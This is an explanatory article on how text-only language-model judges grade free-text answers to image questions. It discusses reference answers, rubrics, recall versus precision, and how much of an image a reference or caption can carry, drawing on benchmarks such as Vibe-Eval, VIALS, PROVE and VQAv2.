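# Grading answers about images with a judge that cannot see them

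## How a model that sees no image grades answers about one

Visual question answering means answering questions about pictures, such as how many people are waiting at a bus stop or what a road sign says. Researchers use it to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A benchmark for the task is a fixed set of images and questions, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly.

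A few lines of code can grade answers to multiple-choice questions. Free-text answers are harder to grade because "17 cm" and "a little under seven inches" can both be right answers to the same question. People can grade them, but the number of answers grows quickly. Ten models that each answer 161 questions three times produce 4,830 answers. Many benchmark developers therefore use a judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, which are called candidate answers.

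A judge usually grades against a reference answer written in advance and treated as correct. Some benchmarks add a rubric, a list of criteria that a candidate answer must meet. If the question is which of two parked cars is breaking the rules and why, the reference answer might be one sentence saying that the red car is parked in front of a fire hydrant. The rubric would list picking the red car and mentioning the hydrant as separate criteria.

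A text-only judge receives the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and the rubric if there is one, but not the image. Some text-only judges are vision-language models that could read the image if they were given it. An image-aware judge does receive the image. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), for instance, prompts its judge to examine the image attentively before rating a response from 1 to 5.

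A judge that sees the image can also be given a reference answer. In *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), the judge receives the image, the correct answer "for orientation", and the candidate's answer with its explanation. Among other things, it rates from 0 to 5 how well the explanation fits the image, which it could not determine from a reference that names only the correct option.

The same model can grade some outputs without an image and others with one. *AdaptVision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to zoom in on part of an image when a low-resolution copy was not enough, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade both the final answer and the choice of region. To grade the answer, GPT-4o received the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returned 1 or 0. To grade the choice of region, it received the question and the cropped piece of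 the image. It needed to see the crop because there was no reference for which crops were useful.

### One grading from start to finish

In 2024, the AI company Reka published a benchmark of 269 image questions with human-written reference answers. Reka Core, the company's own vision-language model, graded responses without seeing the images. *Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the judge's gradings in full.

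The image shows a pair of scissors and a measuring tape, and the question is how long the scissors are. The candidate answer is about 20 cm, based on a reading that starts at 0 and puts the tip of the scissors at the 20 cm mark. In the reference answer, the scissors start near the 113 cm mark and end near the 130 cm mark, so they are about 17 cm long.

The judge's prompt consists of these three texts, each under a label, and a few lines of instructions. The judge must decide whether the response "correctly matches the ground truth," write an explanation, and then give a whole-number rating from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct). The instructions also mention that the exchange is about an image a user shared. The printed prompt has no rule about partial credit or how many centimeters of error to forgive.

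Reka Core rated the response 2, explaining that it was "not completely incorrect" because it had tried to measure the scissors with the tape, but that its measurement was significantly off.

The judge could do all of this without the picture. It compared 20 with 17, found a mismatch, and gave one point above the minimum for a sensible method. It could also have found the cause of the error from the text, since the candidate starts measuring at 0 and the reference starts at 113, but its explanation does not mention this. Both starting points are visual claims, statements whose truth depends on what the image shows. The candidate's description of the tape as yellow is another visual claim, but the judge could not check it because the reference answer does not mention the tape's color.

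The rating also depends on the reference being correct. Suppose the person who wrote the reference had misread the tape and the scissors were really 20 cm long. The judge would presumably have given the same 2, which would be a false rejection, where the judge fails an answer that the image shows to be right. A candidate that repeated the mistaken 17 cm would have received a high rating, which would be a false acceptance, where the judge passes an answer that the image shows to be wrong. The judge could not have detected either mistake from its input.

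### From string matching to reference answers

Earlier benchmarks did not use a judge. VQAv2, a widely used collection from 2017, has short answers, and each question comes with annotations from several people, according to *LookBack* (2026). A program extracts the model's answer and checks it against theirs. This works as long as models reply in a word or two. A model that replies with a full sentence, or with a synonym that no annotator used, can be marked wrong even though it read the picture correctly.

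By 2023, models were replying in paragraphs. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, a vision-language model built to hold conversations about images. To score its answers, they used a text-only version of GPT-4 as the judge and gave it a written substitute for each picture. For 30 photographs from COCO, a public image collection, the substitute consisted of captions and the name of each object with the coordinates of a box around it.

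LLaVA answered each question from the image, and GPT-4 answered it from the captions and boxes. GPT-4 then judged both answers, given the question, the captions and the boxes. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explained its scores. LLaVA's result was its score as a percentage of GPT-4's, which was 85.1% on the 90 questions about these photographs. For a harder set of 24 images, including memes and paintings, the researchers wrote detailed descriptions by hand, and LLaVA reached 67.3%.

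This judge had more information about the picture than Reka's did, because captions and boxes describe the whole scene, not just the answer to one question. But the reference answer against which LLaVA's was judged also came from a model that had not seen the photograph. In the set of 30 photographs, the questions also came from a procedure in which GPT-4 worked from text about the image. The test was therefore unlikely to cover details that the captions and boxes left out, and if LLaVA mentioned one, the judge could not tell whether it was correct or invented.

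Vibe-Eval replaced the description of the scene with a person's answer to the specific question. This is now the common form of text-only grading, and it has spread from testing models to training them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and is rewarded for the good ones, so every answer must be graded automatically. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *VisionThink* that most such training on images had stayed with tasks like visual mathematics, where a fixed rule can check the result. To train on other kinds of tasks, they had a language model compare each answer with the reference answer "purely in text" and return only 0 or 1, a restriction meant to reduce misjudgments. Lin and colleagues modeled their own answer-grading prompt on the one in *VisionThink*.

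### What judges receive in 2026

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a current text-only judge. Its benchmark has 161 questions about images biologists work with, such as gel blots and maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA). The judge is GPT-5-mini, a fast and inexpensive model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate's final answer. Where experts decided several values are acceptable, it also receives the permitted range.

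A program cuts off the candidate's reasoning and gives the judge only the text after a fixed answer marker. This removes most of the visual claims that the judge could not have checked, such as the yellow tape in the scissors example. It also means that a model can misread the image, arrive at the right value by luck, and still pass.

The judge is told in its prompt that it does not see the image and that it is "grading, not solving", so it must not work out its own answer. Wording and formatting may differ from the reference, but numbers must match exactly unless there is a permitted range, and a count that is off by one is always wrong. On 4,685 answers the judge agreed with human experts 99.9% of the time, which leaves about five disagreements. This is strong evidence that a cheap model can match short answers to short references, but it doesn't show that the references are right. The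 benchmark relies on people to check the references. At least one further expert answered each question without seeing the original answer, and a question stayed in only if the experts agreed or reached a consensus in later review.

The judge sees the image in only one case. In some questions, the reference answer names a sample, the candidate's answer gives its lane number, and only the image shows which sample is in which lane. The judge then returns a special label, and a second call to the same model includes the image, which the model may use only to match lane numbers to samples. This happened in well under 1% of gradings.

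Other 2026 benchmarks give their judges similar inputs but different rules. *VISTAQA* (2026) supplies the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, along with instructions for particular types of question. For questions that require reading text in the image, the judge ignores differences in capitalization but not wrong characters. For questions about an object that is not in the image, it accepts only answers that clearly indicate the object is absent or explain that the image does not settle the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven vision-language models on questions about 540 images, using as the judge Qwen3-14B, a language model that takes no image input.

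On one of its benchmarks, *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) uses the language model only to copy out the final answer from a longer reply. The model's instructions state that it does not see the image and "must not judge whether the answer is right". A separate step compares the copied answer with the correct one. For counts and multiple-choice questions, this is close to the old string matching.

### Why the image stays out

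GPT-4 graded LLaVA from captions because it could not read images. GPT-5-mini can, as its occasional second call in VIALS shows, and attaching an image to a request is easy. Developers who still withhold the image have a few reasons, some better than others.

One reason to grade without the image is cost. Models process images as tokens, and providers charge by the token. Yang and colleagues report that a photo of 2048 by 1024 pixels takes up 2,678 tokens in the model Qwen2.5-VL, while the candidate answer may need only ten. For a benchmark, the added cost of including the image is small. Lau and colleagues put the cost of one attempt at a VIALS question by Gemini 3.7 Flash, image included, at $0.007. At that price, grading all 4,830 answers in their main evaluation with the images would cost about $34. Training requires far more grading. Yang and colleagues collected 130,000 questions and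 sampled 16 answers to each during training, so a single pass would require about two million gradings and, with photos of that size, more than five billion additional tokens.

Another reason is repeatability, meaning that the same answers should get the same grades each time. Text-only judges do well here. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade one set of LLaVA's answers three times, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.3 points. Across three fresh sets of answers it was 2.0, so most of the variation came from LLaVA rather than the judge. *Describe, Don't Ask* uses the same judge model throughout and sets its temperature, which controls how much chance enters the output, to zero. An image-aware judge could use the same settings, though, and might be nearly as steady. The text-only arrangement adds a complete written record, so anyone with the questions, references and answers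 can repeat the grading with any language model, including one that cannot read images.

The best reason to withhold the image is that a judge that can see it may rely on its own misreading instead of the reference answer. In the scissors example, the judge and the model that misread the tape were both Reka Core. Given the photograph, the judge might also have read 20 cm and accepted the wrong answer. In VIALS, independent experts spent 16 minutes on an average question, and the best vision-language models answered only 26.5% correctly. A judge of similar ability that relied on its own reading would be replacing the experts' reading with one that is wrong about three times in four. Yang and colleagues also cite the limitations of vision-language models as a reason to judge in text, and Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, withhold the image because this "keeps the judge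 from re-adjudicating perception".

The argument holds only while the people who write the references read the images better than the judge would. On questions where models have caught up, a judge that sees the image could catch a bad reference that a text-only judge would grade against. It is less clear that judges would use the image this way. Padlewski and colleagues found in early experiments that showing the judge the image did not bring its ratings closer to human preferences, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that image-aware judges comparing two answers did almost as well without the image.

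## Which questions a reference answer can settle

A text-only judge's verdict depends only on the text it receives, apart from any small chance variation between runs. Replacing the photograph without changing the text would leave the judge's input the same, so the change could not affect the verdict.

A judge that sees only the text often can't tell whether the candidate answer is true. *Trust but Verify*, a Salesforce paper (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a photo of puppies. The question is how many puppies there are, the correct answer is "four", and a vision-language model replies that there are four labradoodle puppies.

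Two photographs, one of four labradoodles and one of four beagles, could have the same question, reference and candidate answer. The candidate answer is true of the first photograph and partly false of the second, but the judge sees only the text, so it must treat both alike. Whatever it decides about the breed will be wrong for one of them. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the text doesn't show which breed is in the photograph.

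A text-only judge is reliable only when the question and the reference answer are enough to determine whether the candidate answer is true. If the question is how many dogs are in the picture and the reference is "four", the judge can accept "four" and reject "three". It can't tell whether "four labradoodles" is correct, because the reference doesn't give the breed.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, state the first part of this argument formally. To score a judge, they edit an image so that the correct verdict flips, keep the text fixed, and measure how often the judge's verdict changes. They then subtract how often it changes after an edit that should make no difference. A judge whose verdict is a function of the text alone always scores zero. They also prove that such a judge can have any accuracy from 0 to 100%, since its verdicts can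 happen to match the truth on any share of the items.

In a benchmark, the reference answer matches the picture because someone looked at the picture and wrote the answer down. A judge that compares candidate answers with the reference will be right as long as the reference covers what they claim. This is how the judge in VIALS could agree with experts almost every time.

### Matching an answer and checking it

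Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for text-only questions in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They distinguish verifying an answer, which means deciding whether it is among the possible correct answers, from matching it, which means deciding whether it is equivalent to one reference answer.

Matching an answer to a reference was much easier for the tested models than verifying it without one. On mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek-V3 reached an agreement of 0.72 with the true grades when it verified answers without a reference, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When it had a reference to match, it reached 0.98. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 400 times smaller, reached 0.97 by matching. Yang and colleagues report a similar result for questions about images. Their user study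 found no misclassifications in 1,000 gradings by their text-only judge. If those gradings were a fair sample, the true error rate is probably below about 0.3%.

Matching an answer to a reference can replace verifying it only if the question has essentially one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues require the question to be specific enough that a reader could infer only the correct answer or a paraphrase of it. One of their counterexamples is a task that asks for a graph containing a cycle. Many graphs would be correct, and checking one for a cycle can be easier than comparing it with a reference graph. A visual equivalent would be "Name something on the table." If the reference is "a lamp" and the candidate answer is "a book", a text-only judge can tell that the two differ but not whether there is also a book on the table.

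### Recall and precision

Candidate answers often contain more than the reference does, so it is useful to grade recall and precision separately. Recall is the share of the reference's content that appears in the candidate answer. Precision is the share of the candidate's visual claims that are true of the image. The labradoodle answer has full recall because it contains "four", but its precision depends on whether the breed is correct.

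A text-only judge can measure recall because it has both the reference and the answer. It can measure precision only in part. Some of the answer's visual claims agree with the reference or contradict it, and general knowledge rules out a few more, but the judge can't check the rest.

Benchmarks have different rules for these extra claims. Guo and colleagues tell their judge that extra correct detail "neither helps nor hurts" and that extra incorrect detail matters only if it contradicts a criterion in the rubric. The grade therefore mostly measures recall, and a model can invent details that the rubric does not cover without losing points.

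*SUPERGLASSES* (2026), a benchmark of vision-language models for smart glasses, instructs its judge, the language model Qwen2.5-32B, to fail any answer that leaves out key details or includes incorrect information. The judge can identify a claim as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer. If the reference does not cover a claim, the judge can either let all such claims pass, which leads to false acceptances, or treat them all as incorrect, which leads to false rejections. Changing the instruction can trade one kind of error for the other, but it can't give the judge the information it needs to check these claims.

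*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it tested four judges on whether text documents were still current. When the judges had a correct record of which documents had been replaced, their findings nearly matched a simple lookup in the record. When the record had gaps, a truthful warning about the gaps helped three of the four judges recover most of the cases they would have missed, but it also brought back false alarms that the record had removed. A reference answer has the same role as the record, and its completeness limits what the judge can find.

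*VisProve* (2026), which covers questions about scientific documents, uses GPT-5.6 Luna as a text-only judge on 50 of its 409 test items. The judge rates answers from 0 to 5 for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the reference. Because the judge does not inspect the visual evidence, the researchers treat its score as auxiliary and leave it out of the overall result.

Some benchmarks report recall and precision separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark with about 1,500 image questions and two scores. Coverage is the percentage of answers that include the facts annotators marked as essential. No-Contradiction is the percentage that contradict neither the annotators' facts, common knowledge nor the image, so it depends on more than the written reference.

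The two scores ranked the models of the time differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on Coverage, which measures recall, by 67.7% to 59.9%, but GPT-5 did better on No-Contradiction, by 64.7% to 58.8%.

### How PROVE measures both

Prabhu and colleagues built the benchmark PROVE (Programmatic VLM Evaluation) to measure the recall and precision of free-text answers. They began with 5,000 images, each with a human-written caption, averaging 136 words, and a scene graph, which lists the objects in the caption, their attributes and the relations between them. GPT-4o used the caption and the graph to write questions and answers, each with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. The researchers discarded a question if its program failed or returned a different answer. They then removed about half of the remaining questions for other flaws, such as being ambiguous or trivial, and kept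 about 10,500.

To grade a candidate answer, a language model first splits it into small claims. The labradoodle answer becomes three claims: there are puppies, there are four of them, and they are labradoodles. Two formulas then calculate the scores, so no judge gives an overall verdict.

The helpfulness score, hscore, measures recall:

$$\text{hscore}(\hat{A})=\frac{1}{|g(A)-g(Q)|}\sum_{t\,\in\,g(A)-g(Q)}\;\max_{t'\in\,g(\hat{A})}\text{sim}(t,t')$$

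Here $\hat{A}$ is the candidate answer, $A$ is the reference answer, $Q$ is the question, and $g$ turns a text into its set of claims. The formula leaves out claims already in the question, so repeating that there are puppies doesn't raise the score. For each remaining claim in the reference, it measures the similarity to the closest claim in the candidate answer, then averages these similarities. In the puppies example, the only remaining claim is the count, which the candidate answer contains, so the answer's helpfulness is 100%.

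The truthfulness score, tscore, measures precision:

$$\text{tscore}(\hat{A})=\frac{1}{|g(\hat{A})|}\sum_{t'\in\,g(\hat{A})}\max\Big(\max_{t\,\in\,g(C)}\text{sim}(t',t),\;p(I\models t')\Big)$$

This formula gives each claim in the candidate answer the higher of two numbers: its similarity to the closest claim in the full caption, $C$, and the probability, estimated by a separate model, that the image, $I$, supports it.

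The image is included because, as the researchers write, "no caption can capture every aspect of an image". Without the image, a true detail missing from the caption would look invented. PROVE's long caption of the puppies names their breed, but with a short caption such as "four puppies placed on a light blue rug", only the image could confirm the breed.

The 2024 version of the paper tested 13 vision-language models, all since surpassed by newer ones. GPT-4o had the highest helpfulness, 76.5, and a truthfulness of 80.9. LLaVA-1.5, with only 7 billion parameters, was less helpful at 72.7 but had the highest truthfulness, 82.6. The correlation between the two scores across models was 0.03, so in this group, how much of the reference a model's answers contained barely predicted whether their claims were true. But 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction,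 and their truthfulness scores were all within about five points of each other.

The researchers also compared the scores with human ratings of four models' answers to 170 questions. The helpfulness scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.81, and the truthfulness scores at only 0.45. Precision was harder to measure even with the image available.

A wrong answer could still get a high helpfulness score if its wording was similar to the reference answer. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o read 10:10 on a pocket watch that showed 8:30 and got 73.7 for helpfulness. In the published version, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) count a claim only if its similarity or probability is above 0.75, and they use a different model to check claims against the image. With these changes, helpfulness and truthfulness were still weakly correlated, at 0.1, and the correlation between truthfulness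 and human ratings rose to 0.57.

With the image check, the score overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average. When the check was removed, the score underestimated truthfulness by 15%, and its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.39. So a detailed caption was enough to judge some claims, but many true claims were missing from it.

The same comparison included three language models as judges, including GPT-4o-mini. Their correlations with human ratings were 0.41 to 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.20 to 0.32 for truthfulness. These were small models. A current judge would probably be better at comparing answers, but it would still have no basis for judging claims that the text it is given does not cover.

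### Sorting the questions

Before choosing a text-only judge, a benchmark developer can test each question on people. Would two careful people who have not seen the picture agree on every answer that models are likely to give? The test takes four steps:

1. Collect likely answers by running several models of different strengths. Keep the wrong answers and the long ones, since a question may look simple until a model adds a breed.
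2. Give two people the question, the reference and these answers, but not the picture. Each of them separately marks every answer as right, wrong or impossible to tell.
3. Sort the question. It is settled if both people mark every answer right or wrong and agree. It is partly settled if they agree on the main point but not on additional claims or borderline values. It is not settled if the reference leaves the main point, or much of what the answers contain, open.
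4. Have someone who can see the picture check a sample. Two people can agree because they share a false assumption, or because the reference itself is wrong.

For the puppies question, the second step might produce these results:

| Candidate answer | What the two people can decide |
|---|---|
| Four | Right |
| Three | Wrong |
| Several | Depends on the rule for vague answers |
| Four labradoodle puppies | The count is right, but the breed is impossible to tell |
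| Four puppies and an adult dog | The count is right, but the adult dog is impossible to tell |

A reference answer can settle even a counting question only if the judge grades the count alone. The developer can ensure this by asking the model for only a number or, as in VIALS, by passing only the final answer to the judge.

**Counting questions** are the easiest to settle. One question from Padlewski and colleagues asks for the number of pillows in each color of the rainbow. The reference lists four yellow, one orange and one red. Reka Core answered three yellow, one orange and one red, a mismatch that a judge can detect without the image. The judge gave this answer 3 out of 5, but the judge in *VISTAQA* would have to fail it, because that benchmark requires exact counts unless the reference allows a range. The reference is enough to show that the answer is wrong, but the developer has to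 decide whether a near miss earns any credit.

A reference answer often only partly settles whether a reading from a chart is correct. Suppose the reference puts a bar at 42% and the candidate answer is 41%. Whether that is close enough depends on how finely the axis is marked, which two people grading without the chart can't see. They could agree if the reference stated a tolerance.

Explanations also cause trouble for a text-only judge. Another question from Padlewski and colleagues shows a chart comparing three methods and asks for a ranking. GPT-4V reversed the reference's order, so the judge can mark the ranking wrong from the text alone. But GPT-4V also described the methods' lines as blue, teal and orange, which the judge can't check because the reference doesn't mention colors. The reference's explanation also mislabels the "visual" method as "the audio method". Someone looking at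 the chart could probably work out what the writer meant, but a text-only judge might be confused.

A reference answer usually does not settle whether an open description is correct. One task in the benchmark from Cheng and colleagues asks for an elaborate description of a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the last two in yellow so that they spell "HI". The annotators listed four essential facts and three others. The candidate answer includes all four essential facts but describes the artist's name as white text in the corner of the mural. One of the other listed facts is that the name is in black text below the mural, so a judge could catch this error without seeing the image.

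It could do so only because an annotator had written down where the name was. The same answer also describes a sky-blue background, sans-serif letters and a photo taken at eye level, which none of the seven facts cover. Two people without the picture could agree that the answer contains the essential facts, but not that its description is accurate.

A text-only judge can grade questions that the reference answer fully settles. If the reference settles only part of a question, the developer can grade just that part and report the result as recall, or narrow the question to that part. For the remaining questions, the developer can write a fuller reference, use a judge that sees the image, or drop the questions.

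### Filtering in practice

Padlewski and colleagues used a rule of this kind for Vibe-Eval, aiming to keep only questions where the reference was enough to judge an answer without the image. Each question and reference went through two rounds of independent review.

Some unsuitable items still got through. The researchers admit that a question that seems clear to a person can be ambiguous to a text-based judge, possibly because the judge lacks common sense or cannot see the picture. They noticed some of these cases only when they read the judge's explanations and saw that it had clearly misunderstood. They then rewrote the questions or references.

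The two people in the sorting test should not have seen the picture, because people who know it may fill gaps in the text without noticing. Reading explanations is a useful second check, but it catches only the misunderstandings that appear in those explanations.

Guo and colleagues filtered much more heavily, keeping only 522 of 3,466 questions (15.1%). They wanted questions whose answers were "forced rather than merely plausible", and each question had to pass three rounds of independent review. Reviewers rejected questions for ambiguity, but also for testing plain perception instead of inference. When 20 people answered the remaining questions, the judge passed 93.1% of their answers, which suggests that most of the reference answers were forced. But these people had the images and videos, so the result does not show that the reference answers are sufficient without them.

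One surviving question asks who in a room is paying the least attention to a meeting. The reference answer is a blonde woman seated behind a man in a blue shirt, and GPT-6 Astra's answer was an older man with glasses. These are plainly different people, so a text-only judge can mark the answer wrong. If the model had answered "the woman by the door", the judge could not have known whether this was the same woman. A reference answer can settle a question about a person or an object only if it includes enough detail for the judge to recognize the same person or object from a different description.

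Strict filtering also narrows what a benchmark measures. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that PROVE may exclude some kinds of questions because they are hard to verify. A model could do well on the remaining questions and still make many errors in the long descriptions that the filter removed.

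## Writing a reference answer that carries enough of the image

Language models tend to grade generously without a reference answer. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give credit for wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human annotators generally agreed with the changes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ratings from the 12 judge models also clustered near the top of the scale when there was no reference.

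How much a text-only judge can check depends on the form of the reference answer. Suppose a photo shows a café entrance, and the question is whether someone in a wheelchair could get in without help.

| Form of reference | Example | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers from several people | "No", "no", "not easily", "no" | The conclusion |
| Worked answer | "No. There is a step up to the door and no ramp." | The conclusion and the main reason |
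| Description written for the question | "One concrete step leads up to the door. There is no ramp or handrail. The door is wide and stands open." | The conclusion and most claims about the entrance |
| Required criteria | "Answers no" and "Mentions the step" | Whether the answer contains each required point |

Reference answers range from short answers to descriptions of the image, and those that give the judge more information about the image take longer to write. Criteria give no more of this information than a worked answer, but they specify which parts an answer must contain.

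### Several short answers

VQAv2 has ten short answers to each question, each from a different person. A program scores a model's answer with a formula from 2015 called VQA accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(a)=\min\left(\frac{n(a)}{3},\,1\right)$$

Here $n(a)$ is the number of people who gave exactly the answer $a$, so under the formula alone, an answer that three people gave gets full credit. The standard implementation averages the formula's score over every group of nine people out of the ten, so an answer that one person gave scores 0.3, and full credit requires four people.

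Short answers are quick to write, and ten of them capture some of the variation in wording. For one question about which country's flag was in the picture, people wrote both "usa" and "united states of america", but a model that answered "american" still scored zero.

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) examines 400 answers that scored below 0.5 even though at least four out of five people had judged them correct. In about a third, the question had several good answers. In 28%, the model's answer was either more detailed or less detailed than the references, and in 21% it was a synonym of a reference.

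LAVE replaces the formula with a text-only judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answers, the candidate answer and eight graded examples. It writes a short justification and gives a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. To reduce noise, LAVE first removes any reference answer that is less than a quarter as common as the most common one.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's rank correlation with human ratings of about 22,100 answers was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy. Five people rated each answer while looking at the image, without seeing the references. LAVE helped much more when there was only one reference. For answers by the model BLIP-2, it raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.60 on a dataset with one reference per question, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 on VQAv2, which has ten. Ten references presumably cover many of the alternative wordings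 that a judge would otherwise have to recognize.

These models are now old, but string matching still rejects many good answers. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, collected about 37,000 answers that the official scoring rules of six benchmarks had marked wrong, and had a text-only judge compare them with the references. On ST-VQA, which tests reading text in photographs, the judge accepted 28 to 48% of each model's supposed errors, including "Air France" where the reference was "Airfrance". On machine-written chart questions, it accepted at most 4%. People checked 570 of the answers the rules had rejected and found that 97.6% of the judge's acceptances were right.

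The difference comes largely from the kind of answer. The judge overturned 39% of the rejections when the answer was a list and 36% when it was text read from the image, but far fewer when it was a number, a date, or yes or no. So a short reference and a simple program may be enough to grade a count, while a name or a list needs a judge or a longer set of accepted wordings.

A judge can't make up for a correct answer that is missing from the references. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) studied text questions and found that judging by the references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The researchers also collected 26 answers that had been marked wrong against the references but that people found correct. Judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while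 judges that also received relevant facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. For an image question, the equivalent of those facts is more text about the picture.

### A worked answer

A worked answer gives the conclusion and the visible evidence for it. The reference answers in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo et al.) average 67.5 words, about twice as long as the questions. One question asks which of the hot-air balloons on the ground needs the most inflating before it can launch. The reference answer names the black and white soccer-ball balloon at the far right, which is still a low mound of fabric, and describes two other balloons as already partly filled and a fourth as upright.

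The extra detail helps the judge tell which balloon a candidate means. If a candidate wrote "the flat one at the edge of the field" without mentioning a soccer ball, the judge could still match it to the reference. GPT-6 Astra chose a partly inflated brown-and-blue balloon in the center, which differs from the reference in color, position and shape.

Worked answers are especially useful when the answer isn't directly visible. Guo and colleagues point out that in many academic benchmarks, replacing the image with a complete enough description would preserve the task. Their own questions require an inference beyond what such a description provides. One question is whether two more books would fit in front of a light blue book on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra answered no because the light blue book was almost touching the separator. The reference answer is yes, because the books could be pushed more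 upright, which would close the gaps between them. A judge given an accurate description of every gap on the shelf could still make the same mistake.

The drawback is that people can reach the same conclusion from different evidence. If a candidate answer is that the wheelchair user can't get in because the door is too narrow, and the reference mentions only the step, the judge can detect that the reasons differ but can't check whether the door is too narrow. The developer has to decide whether the reason counts. If it does, the reference should include every reason a careful viewer might give; otherwise, the judge should grade only the conclusion.

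A longer reference also contains more visual claims that could be wrong, such as the mislabeled "audio method" in Vibe-Eval. Reviewers need to check the supporting details as well as the conclusion.

### A description written for the question

A description gives the judge information about the picture without committing it to one answer. *VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) contains 592 instructions about images, ranging from simple questions to requests for poems. Crowdworkers described each image with its instruction in mind, and had to include enough for someone with only the text to carry out the instruction. When an instruction concerned the colors of some Skittles, for example, the worker listed the exact colors.

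To test whether this was worth the effort, the researchers gave GPT-4 150 of the instructions with text describing the images. It answered 91% correctly with the workers' descriptions, but only 31% with general captions from BLIP-2, a model that can describe images. A current model would write better captions than BLIP-2, but unless it was given the instruction, it would still have to guess which details mattered.

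GPT-4 also served as the judge. It received the instruction, the description and two candidate answers, and chose the better answer. Five people judged 690 of the same pairs. On the 336 pairs where all five agreed, GPT-4 matched their choice 93% of the time according to the paper's results section, or 94% according to its introduction. The next best automatic measure, which compares the answers' wording and meaning with a reference, matched 80% of the time, and choosing the longer answer matched 60% of the time. People disagreed about the other half of the pairs, so the 93% applies only to the clearer cases.

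GPT-4 agreed slightly less with people when it was given a reference answer as well as the description. One of the instructions, which may help explain why, asks for a country song title based on the advice printed on a jeep's wheel cover, which begins "Quit your Job, Buy a Ticket". The reference is "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound", but many other titles would be just as good. To grade them, the judge needs the text on the wheel cover, and comparing them with one title could make its grades less accurate.

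*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found a much stronger effect of this kind in text. When a judge checked summaries of news articles, giving it the article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. This suggests developers should use a reference answer when a question has one correct answer, and a description of the image when it has many.

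The same experiments suggest that the description can be short if the writer chooses the right details. With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole text. Choosing the relevant parts of a photograph in advance is harder, because candidates may mention things the writer didn't expect. The developer can first collect answers from several models, as in the sorting test, and ask the writer to cover the claims in them.

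Descriptions take more work when there are several images. Bitton and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reference answer from each description, and human checkers accepted 91.5% of the answers for single images but only 63% for sets of images. Most of the rejections for sets came from errors by GPT-4 rather than problems in the descriptions, which is a reason for a person to write or check the final answer even when the description is good.

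### How much of a picture fits into a caption

A description that worked for any question about an image would save the developer from writing a new one for each question. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a description would leave out, using 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. A vision-language model captioned each image without knowing the questions, and the language model Qwen2.5-72B tried to answer them from the caption alone.

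GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when it saw the images. Qwen2.5, working from GPT-5's captions, scored about 9 percentage points lower. Some of this loss may come from Qwen2.5 misreading a caption, so it is probably an overestimate of what the captions left out.

The loss depended on the type of image. For GPT-5's captions, it was 5 points on shopping pages, 7 on documents, 11 on everyday photographs and 14 on scenes for robots. Captions of photographs and documents most often left out spatial relations, fine-grained attributes and page structure. Even the longer captions of robot scenes lacked details about the task and what was happening. A text-only judge with a general caption would have trouble checking claims about these details.

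Longer captions helped only up to a point. Scores rose by about 34 points when the average length rose from 21 to 317 words, but another 154 words added less than half a point. Prompting with a list of topics to cover made the captions worse. On documents, GPT-5 scored 90 when asked for a long caption and 72 when given the list. In one example, it filled in the topics like a form, with little detail under each.

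Models wrote these captions, and a careful person might write better ones. Still, telling the writer the question seems to help more than making a general description longer. Mañas and colleagues also tried giving their judge a human-written caption along with the short references. The overall correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669, although it rose by about 0.01 to 0.02 on the dataset with only one reference per question.

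### Separate required criteria

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the person who wrote each question also wrote its reference answer and rubric, and the judge had to be able to check each criterion against the reference. There are 723 criteria for 522 questions, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its question.

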